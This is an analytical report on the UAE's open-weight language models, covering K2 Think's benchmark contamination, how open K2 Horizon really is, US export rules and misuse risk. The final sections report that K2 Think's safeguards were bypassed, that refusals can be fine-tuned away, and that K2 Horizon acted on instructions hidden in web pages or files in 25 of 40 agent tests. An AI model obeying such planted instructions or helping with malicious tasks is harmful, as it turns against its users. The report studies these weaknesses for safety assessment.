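The developers tested this whole system on four sets of competition mathematics problems. They reported an average score of 67.99, just ahead of the 67.20 they measured for GPT-OSS 120B, an OpenAI open-weight model with almost four times as many parameters.

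Within days, the SRI Lab at ETH Zurich published *Debunking the Claims of K2-Think* (2025). The lab helps run MathArena, which tests models on recent mathematics competitions. The lab found that at least 87 of the 173 Omni-MATH problems in K2 Think's evaluation were also in its training data. About 22% of the LiveCodeBench programming problems in the evaluation were in the fine-tuning data too. The makers of that dataset had removed only problems published after October 2024, but K2 Think's developers tested on problems going back to July 2024.

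The comparisons were also unequal. K2 Think had three attempts at each problem and help from an outside model that the developers did not identify, while its rivals had one attempt and no help. The same planning and selection steps would probably have raised the rivals' scores too. Calling the result the work of a 32-billion-parameter model is also misleading, because a second model of unknown size writes the plans and picks the answers.

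The lab also said the rivals' scores were too low. K2 Think's developers ran GPT-OSS at medium reasoning effort, although OpenAI offers a high setting. The scores they gave for Alibaba's Qwen3 models seemed to come from older versions than the ones released that July.

The lab's last complaint was about the average. The developers weighted each test by its number of problems, so Omni-MATH, the contaminated one, made up 66% of the total. If all four tests count equally, GPT-OSS 120B leads 78.5 to 76.6 on the published scores, even though it ran at medium effort and K2 Think had three attempts.

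In the lab's own tests, K2 Think without the outside help performed slightly worse than other models of similar size, including Nvidia's Nemotron 32B, which also starts from Qwen2.5. The lab still called K2 Think competitive, so the dispute was over how it compared with its rivals. A competent 32-billion-parameter model would have been a respectable result for a young institute, but it would not have supported the launch claims.

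The lab found the contamination by searching K2 Think's training datasets for the test questions, which it could do only because the developers had used public datasets and named them. Several of the developers had helped build one of those datasets, which makes the oversight harder to excuse. LLM360 had argued in 2023 that open data would make such leaks easier to study, and the case of K2 Think, its makers' next big release, supported that claim.

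However, the check covered only the data the developers had added. Outsiders cannot search Alibaba's training data for Qwen2.5, or the data behind most of the rival models in the comparison. Some of those models may be just as contaminated. A lab that publishes its data therefore risks embarrassment that its competitors avoid. This discourages publication, especially where prestige is one of the reasons for publishing. To its credit, MBZUAI published more after the dispute.

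### A base model of its own

Three months later MBZUAI's institute, IFM, released K2-V2, a 70-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on about 12 trillion tokens, nearly nine times as many as K2-65B. *K2-V2* (K2 Team, 2025) describes it as "360-open". The team published the data for pre-training (the long first stage on general text), mid-training (a shorter stage that added long documents and reasoning examples) and fine-tuning.

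The team explained this by noting that reinforcement learning seems to work well on some models and poorly on others. They suspected that the cause often lies in the base model's training data. If that data included thousands of worked algebra problems, a little reinforcement learning may only bring out abilities the model already has, rather than add new ones. Researchers could not separate these two effects in K2 Think, which used Qwen2.5 as its base, but with K2-V2 they can inspect the training data.

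K2-V2 outperformed Qwen2.5-72B and approached the much larger Qwen3-235B in the team's own tests. In January 2026, IFM, G42 and the American chip company Cerebras used K2-V2 as the base for K2 Think V2. The launch text, carried in Channel Post MEA's *MBZUAI Launches K2 Think V2*, called the new version "fully sovereign" and the first K2 Think to be open "from end-to-end".

"Sovereign" is a fair word for the weights, since an Abu Dhabi institution had now trained the base model as well as the reasoning layer. "Fully sovereign" goes too far, because an American chip company was a partner in the launch and foreign models had supplied some of the training text. K2-V2's pre-training data includes roughly 950 billion words of questions and answers that the team generated with a small model from the French company Mistral.

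This practice grew with the next generation, K2 Horizon. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *K2-Horizon* that the team used two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to write tasks and demonstrate solutions for the final fine-tuning, and that this improved the result. Earlier in training, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 produced 2.3 million demonstrations of programming work. The institute no longer starts from Chinese weights, but it still trains its models on a good deal of output from Chinese models.

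How much this matters depends on what sovereignty means. These teacher models have open weights, so IFM can keep its copies, and no foreign supplier can switch K2 Horizon off. But if Chinese labs stopped publishing strong models, IFM might find its next generation harder to improve.

### What "fully open" meant in September 2026

K2 Horizon came out on 3 September 2026 as six models, from 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters. MBZUAI announced that every model came with its weights, code, training data and methodology, and IFM's Hector Liu said users could "verify every claim we make along the way". Pakistan's Express Tribune (2026) ran Reuters' report and called the models "fully open-source" in its headline.

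On that day, IFM had promised most of this but not yet released it. On the flagship's model card, *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*, IFM wrote that it had released the final checkpoint and that the intermediate checkpoints, data and training code "will be released". The card for the 36-billion-parameter model, *K2-Horizon-MoVA-36B-A4B*, had the same notice of future release. IFM described the 7-billion-parameter model's data, recipe and code as already public on its card, *K2-Horizon-7B-GGUF*. On *K2 Horizon 32B GGUF*, IFM labelled the 32-billion-parameter model "Stage1" and said the final checkpoint was still to come.

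The German site KIberblick tried the links the next day and reported in *K2 Horizon* (KIberblick, 2026) that the pre-training and mid-training datasets could not be accessed and were not among IFM's 17 public datasets. That casts doubt on both the press release and the 7-billion-parameter model's card. The Apache 2.0 licence, however, was in place for all six models. KIberblick concluded that the announcement was premature rather than fraudulent, and later events mostly support that reading.

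By 17 November, when the technical report appeared, IFM had delivered much of what it had promised. Liu and colleagues list 380 checkpoints, 21.6 terabytes of pre-training data and 17 code repositories. The data would take about two days to download over a gigabit internet connection.

For the later stages, however, the team published only the programs that produced the data, not the 106 million documents and recorded work sessions (1.17 trillion tokens) themselves. Running those programs will produce similar but not identical text, because language models rarely write the same thing twice and some of the programs use web searches.

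| Model | Base | Training data available to outsiders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| K2-65B | From scratch | The exact sequence used |
| K2 Think (September 2025) | Alibaba's Qwen2.5 | The added fine-tuning and reinforcement data, but not Qwen2.5's |
| K2-V2 (December 2025) | From scratch | Pre-training, mid-training and fine-tuning data |
| K2 Horizon (September 2026) | From scratch | Pre-training data; for later stages, the programs that made it |

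The missing files matter more than their size suggests because ETH Zurich found K2 Think's contamination in the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning data, and outsiders cannot fully search K2 Horizon's data from those stages. About a quarter of the recorded sessions came from public datasets, which outsiders can check, but the rest came from IFM's own programs. In this one respect, K2 Horizon is less open than K2-V2 was. It still meets a definition of "fully open" that accepts a recipe in place of the data, and it is far more open than nearly any other model of its size.

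The recipes are useful in themselves. For example, the team chose among three mixtures of training text. In trials with models of 1.5 billion parameters, a mixture heavy in instructions and worked examples scored best, at 40.5, and one heavy in web pages scored worst, at 36.6. The team then used many small training runs to predict scores at about 31 billion parameters, where the web-heavy mixture was predicted to score 57.4 and the instruction-heavy one 55.1. The team chose the web-heavy mixture. It did not train a full-sized model on the instruction-heavy one, so nobody knows whether the choice was right, but another lab now has most of what it would need to test it.

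Liu and colleagues also describe a mistake. In all their programming demonstrations, the code sat in a folder called "workspace". The model learned to rely on this, and its success rate fell by 40% when the code was somewhere else. They fixed the problem by varying the folder. Other developers could easily make the same small mistake, and a company selling access to its model would have little reason to tell them about it.

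Xing said in tbreak's coverage of the launch that science works when others can "see the data, follow the method, reproduce the result". Few groups can afford to reproduce a 375-billion-parameter model, so seeing the data and following the method will matter most. The smaller models help because four of the six share the same pre-training data, so a university could study how size changes a model without training anything.

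### How good K2 Horizon is

Artificial Analysis published an independent score for the flagship on launch day, using its Intelligence Index, which combines tests of reasoning, knowledge, programming and office work. 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026) reported that the flagship scored 47, compared with 17 for its predecessor.

The firm revises the index often, so only scores from the same version are comparable. Version 4.1.1, which Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced on 6 August, was in use on launch day:

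| Model | Weights | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | Closed | 63 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | Closed | 62 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | Open | 57, on version 4.1 |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | Open | 53 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | Open | 53 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B (Alibaba) | Open | 52 |
| K2 Horizon 375B (MBZUAI) | Open | 47 |

Kimi K3's score comes from *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. It dates from July, just before the update, but the update changed most models' scores by less than a point. The scores for the other three Chinese models come from the programmer Simon Willison's blog (Willison, 2026).

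K2 Horizon was therefore well behind the leaders, both open and closed. It compares worst with Qwen 3.8 27B, which scored five points higher with about a fourteenth as many parameters. The flagship uses only 23 billion of its parameters for any one token, which makes it fast, but a user has to store all 375 billion.

IFM's own comparison was more candid than the one for K2 Think. The flagship's card includes GLM 5.2, which beats K2 Horizon on 14 of the 17 tests where both have scores, and it uses Artificial Analysis's results for rivals where available. It also gives the reasoning effort for most rivals with that setting. But it leaves out Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.8, so a reader who saw only the card would think the flagship was closer to the top than it was.

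The smaller models may be stronger for their size. IFM reports that the 7-billion-parameter version solved 70.6% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, compared with 50.8% for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B. These are the institute's own results, and given the dispute over K2 Think, it would be worth waiting for outside tests.

Later scores for the flagship, K2 Horizon, look worse, but the model did not change. On 4 September Artificial Analysis moved to version 4.2, which has harder tests and gives twice the weight to questions that developers cannot see in advance. An index of open models listed K2 Horizon at 37.8 that month, a score that almost certainly comes from this version. Artificial Analysis' *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B* gave a score of 31 by late October, well above the median of 18 for large open-weight models.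 More capable free models are available from China, but K2 Horizon is one of very few models of its size whose training data is disclosed to researchers.

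## US technology ties, China and the risk of misuse, 2023 to 2026

Abu Dhabi's labs depend on American chips. MBZUAI's institute trained K2 Horizon on Nvidia H200 processors, according to Liu and colleagues. Some American politicians fear that such chips, or the skills that go with them, will reach China through the UAE. Critics often confuse this with the separate fears that the Emirati state will gain surveillance or military power and that people anywhere will misuse the models they download. Publishing weights affects these three risks differently.

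### The House committee's letter about G42

On 3 January 2024 Mike Gallagher, chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024), asked the US Commerce Department to consider adding G42 and thirteen subsidiaries and affiliates to its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies. He wrote that G42 worked extensively with China's military, intelligence services and state-owned companies. He cited its relationships with Huawei and the genetics company BGI, and warned that American technology could pass from G42 to its Chinese affiliates. The committee's public summary, *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024), listed Microsoft, Dell and OpenAI among the American companies exposed to this risk.

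Gallagher's list included Inception, which had released Jais four months earlier, but he did not mention Jais or object to published models.

MBZUAI was not on the list, but Gallagher had concerns about it too. He wrote that it had extensive ties to Chinese universities subject to US export controls, and he quoted its chairman telling Chinese state media that he hoped the university would become an example of cooperation between the UAE and China. He also pointed to Petuum, a company founded by MBZUAI's president, Eric Xing. Petuum had signed a research partnership with G42 in June 2023, and the Chinese company Tencent was an early investor. Gallagher wanted Commerce to investigate whether G42 and its chief executive, Peng Xiao, were using these connections for "illicit technology transfer". He did not mention TII.

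The letter cites press reports and documents that the committee had reviewed. It makes a reasonable case for an investigation but describes no instance of an AI chip or model going from G42 to China. Petuum's researchers had just helped MBZUAI publish LLM360's models, data and code, so Chinese labs could already get that work publicly, though this doesn't rule out private transfers.

### From selling Chinese stakes to licence-free chips

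G42 had already begun to move away from China. In December 2023 Xiao told the Financial Times that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. By February 2024 its investment fund had sold its stakes in Chinese companies, including TikTok's owner, ByteDance.

Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, and G42 agreed to run its AI services on Microsoft's cloud. The two companies also signed a binding agreement on security and responsible use, backed by assurances to the US and UAE governments. G42 continued to take part in open-weight releases after the deal, launching K2 Think with MBZUAI the following year.

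During President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the US and the UAE reached a preliminary agreement on AI. It would let the UAE import hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026). That November, the US Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips.

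The biggest change came on 10 July 2026, when the Commerce Department's export control agency, BIS, took the UAE out of two groups of countries facing tighter controls and put it in a group made up mostly of close allies (BIS, 2026). Freifeld reports that the UAE is the only member of that group outside the multilateral export control regimes. The Emirati government, G42 and its subsidiary Core42 can now buy AI chips without a licence, as can several American companies operating in the country. In *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), BIS cited the UAE's defence partnership with the United States and its support during the war with Iran. BIS also cited Emirati commitments to protect sensitive American technology, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026).

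Senator Elizabeth Warren objected, citing reported concerns that technology would reach China. She also said that the royal behind G42 had secretly bought 49% of the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. She called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify (ChinaTechNews, *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX*, 2026). Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, defended the decision and called some of the commentary on it inaccurate (Combs, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, 2026).

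The rule does not clearly cover the two labs. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* lists G42 (with its cloud subsidiary) and Core42 as the only approved Emirati companies. According to Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026), the approval of government agencies does not cover state-owned corporations, contractors or grantees. TII might count as part of an agency, while MBZUAI looks more like a grantee. Either could rent computing power from an approved company instead.

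The approvals of G42 and Core42 expire on 6 April 2027 unless the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives other notice, so the US government still has considerable leverage over Emirati AI.

### How US export rules treat published weights

The US Export Administration Regulations generally don't cover published software or technical information that anyone can obtain without restriction, with exceptions such as some encryption code. A lab that puts weights on a public website therefore doesn't need an American export licence, even if people in China download them.

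In January 2025 Commerce issued an "AI diffusion" rule that would have controlled the export of some model weights for the first time. The House committee's leaders from both parties had backed the plan in *Letter to Secretary Raimondo Calling For Redlines* (2025). The control applied only to closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but it could reach models made abroad with American chips. An Emirati lab might have needed a licence to send a closed model of that size to a foreign partner, but could have published the weights without one.

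Commerce announced on 13 May 2025, two days before the main requirements took effect, that it would withdraw the rule. Combs (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's resignation, US Commerce finalises AI export rule*, reports that Commerce finalised a different AI export rule in November 2026, so a lab planning a release should check the current text.

No Gulf model discussed here comes close to 10²⁶ operations. A common way to estimate training computation is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and then by six. For each token, a model needs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to adjust its weights. For Falcon 180B:

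6 × 180 billion × 3.5 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations

The same formula gives 8.4 × 10²³ for Meta's largest LLaMA 2 model, so Falcon 180B used about 4.5 times as much computation. This roughly agrees with the Department of Government Enablement, which said Falcon 180B used four times as much as LLaMA 2.

K2 Horizon's flagship uses only some of its parameters for each token, so only those count. The token totals for both K2 Horizon models below include pre-training and mid-training:

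| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Operations | Share of 10²⁵ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falcon 180B (2023) | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 38% |
| K2 Horizon 375B (2026) | 23.6 billion | 17.0 trillion | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 24% |
| K2 Horizon 32B (2026) | 32.2 billion | 23.8 trillion | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 46% |

The estimates leave out later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, training that the team discarded, and the compute used to generate about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text. Generating all of that text with a 30-billion-parameter model would add about 0.6 × 10²⁴ operations, too few to take either K2 Horizon model past 10²⁵.

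The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk" and gives its developer extra duties, even if the model is open. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets the threshold at 10²⁶. All three models are below both thresholds, but this is weak evidence of how dangerous they are. K2 Horizon's flagship, for example, was trained with about a third less computation than Falcon 180B and is far more capable.

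### What publication changes for China and for the Emirati state

Publishing weights makes almost no difference to whether chips reach China. A company that wanted to divert chips, or rent them to a prohibited customer, could do so just as easily if every Emirati model were secret. Chip inspections and customer checks address that problem directly.

Publishing models spreads know-how, and fully open releases spread more than weights alone because they include training code and data recipes. Any Chinese lab can read MBZUAI's. But Chinese labs publish stronger models than MBZUAI does, and the K2 Horizon team used several Chinese models to produce its training data, so most of the useful knowledge probably flows from China to Abu Dhabi. This would change if an Emirati lab made a major advance that Chinese labs had not.

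The worry about state power is more about what the Emirati government does in private. Gallagher's letter said that DarkMatter was an affiliate of G42 and developed tools that could spy on dissidents and journalists. TII also had a military connection through Al Bannai, who chaired the defence group EDGE, as Reuters noted in 2023. None of this shows that the armed forces or security services use Falcon or K2, but they could get the weights from the labs without any public release.

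The July 2026 rule matters more here. Skadden notes that the UAE's defence ministry and armed forces can now receive advanced AI chips without a licence. Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* adds that Emirati government bodies now appear eligible for controlled cybersecurity items under a licence exception that used to exclude them. BIS did not highlight this change.

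Publication could still help other governments. A system that transcribes Arabic dialects, as Jais 3's speech model does, would be useful to a security service with thousands of recorded phone calls. A wealthy state could build or buy such a system anyway, but a poorer state might need the free weights. Outside researchers can inspect a published model for political bias or hidden behaviour, but that won't reveal what a ministry does with its modified copy.

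### What a download adds for an attacker

Publishing a model's weights increases the risk of misuse, because TII and MBZUAI can't monitor, fix or recall downloaded copies. Falcon's use policy is unlikely to deter someone planning a crime, and K2 Horizon's Apache licence doesn't include a use policy.

Safeguards inside the model are also fragile. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can fine-tune it until it stops refusing. Fully open releases may make this even easier, because they include checkpoints saved before the developers finished safety training. Soon after K2 Think came out in September 2025, security researchers reported bypassing its safeguards.

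Defenders of open release usually make the marginal-risk argument, counting only the harm a release adds to what people could already do. LLM360's researchers used it for K2-65B in 2025. The argument is stronger for K2 Horizon's flagship, because better free Chinese models were already available when it was released. On Terminal-Bench, which tests whether a model can complete tasks through a computer's command line, IFM reported scores of 77.9% for China's GLM 5.2 and 70.2% for K2 Horizon. Command-line skill is relevant to hacking, though the benchmark doesn't measure hacking itself. A hacker choosing a free model would have little reason to pick the Emirati one, so withholding it would have prevented very little harm.

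The argument is less convincing for models that are the best of their size. In IFM's tests, the 7-billion-parameter K2 Horizon repaired software much better than a slightly larger Qwen model. An attacker who wanted to run a model on an ordinary laptop, without a cloud company noticing, might prefer it. However, an attacker with a more expensive computer could run Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, which scores higher than even the K2 Horizon flagship, so the extra risk is probably small.

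Arabic may be another exception, because a model that writes convincing Gulf or Egyptian dialect would help scammers as well as hospitals. Comparing the general ability of an Arabic model with that of Chinese models doesn't show how much it adds to the risk of scams, so the labs would have to test that separately.

The argument also creates a problem if every lab relies on it. MBZUAI can point to a Chinese model, the Chinese lab can point to an earlier one, and free models keep getting more capable without anyone deciding that the total risk is acceptable. Abu Dhabi can't stop this by itself, but MBZUAI should decide in advance what it would do if one of its models became the strongest open-weight model in the world.

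### What the labs promised

TII and G42 both signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, alongside companies such as OpenAI and Google. The signatories agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in France in February 2025. They also agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). TII's chief executive, Najwa Aaraj, called the institute a "firm believer" in trusted and secure AI and reaffirmed its commitment to open-source models (Stickings, *UAE developers join Google and Microsoft in global AI safety pledge*, 2024).

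G42 (2025) published its frontier AI safety framework on 6 February. Under it, the company monitors whether models can help people develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), one of the biological thresholds is whether a model could enable someone with "only introductory biology experience" to develop a weapon. The framework has four security levels. Its summary mentions open-source release only at the lowest level, for models with no significant security risks, and the second level requires access controls. This approach is sensible for open weights because the developer has to decide before release whether a model needs those controls.

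G42 also promised a governance board, independent audits and annual transparency reports. These commitments matter because frameworks of this kind tend to be vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve of them and estimated that a company adopting every leading practice found among its peers would score 54%, compared with a median of about 18%.

TII missed the deadline for publishing the safety framework it had promised. METR's December 2025 count of published frameworks does not include one from TII, and its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists TII among the signatories that had yet to publish. TII could argue that the commitments apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and that Falcon no longer does. But Naver and Cohere, which were not leading the field either, published frameworks. It would have helped a lot if TII had briefly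 explained when it would consider a Falcon model too dangerous to release.

MBZUAI did not sign the Seoul commitments and is not on METR's list. This is now the bigger gap, because MBZUAI makes the most capable open-weight models in the Gulf. G42's framework does not cover K2 Horizon, because MBZUAI publishes the model itself.

### What the labs tested

In its model card for Falcon 40B, TII warned of bias and advised users to add guardrails before putting the model into a product, which left much of the safety work to them.

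The K2 Horizon team did much more safety testing. The flagship's model card listed many capability scores but no safety tests, and Liu and colleagues didn't report the safety results until November 2026, about eleven weeks after the weights came out. In conversation, the flagship refused almost all openly harmful requests, but only 76% of requests on a test of help with cyberattacks.

It did worse as an agent, meaning a model that can use tools such as a browser or run code. The team gave it 254 malicious tasks and 57 harmless ones and compared it with three Chinese open-weight models:

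| Model | Malicious tasks on which it gave no usable help | Harmless tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2 | 71.6% | 77.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 65.4% | 89.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.7% | 86.0% |
| K2 Horizon 375B | 58.3% | 86.0% |

K2 Horizon was especially vulnerable to instructions hidden in web pages or files, and gave usable help towards the attacker's goal in 25 of 40 such tests. The team attributed many failures to "shallow safety", meaning that the model recognises alarming words better than harmful actions. The team was candid about these weaknesses, and companies that want to use K2 Horizon as an agent should take seriously its advice against letting the model work unattended or with broad authority.

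These results matter less for judging deliberate misuse, because the team tested the model as released, with its safeguards in place, and used fixed prompts rather than attackers who adapt. To estimate how much publishing the model adds to the risk of misuse, the team would need to remove the safeguards and compare the model's dangerous abilities with those of other free models whose safeguards have also been removed.

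The team also wrote tests specific to the UAE, in which K2 Horizon refused 99.5% of harmful requests about subjects such as government bodies, members of the royal family and critical infrastructure. But the team did not test whether the model could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. G42, MBZUAI's partner on K2 Think, lists biological weapons as one of the two dangers it monitors for, so MBZUAI should have run that test before publishing weights it can't take back.
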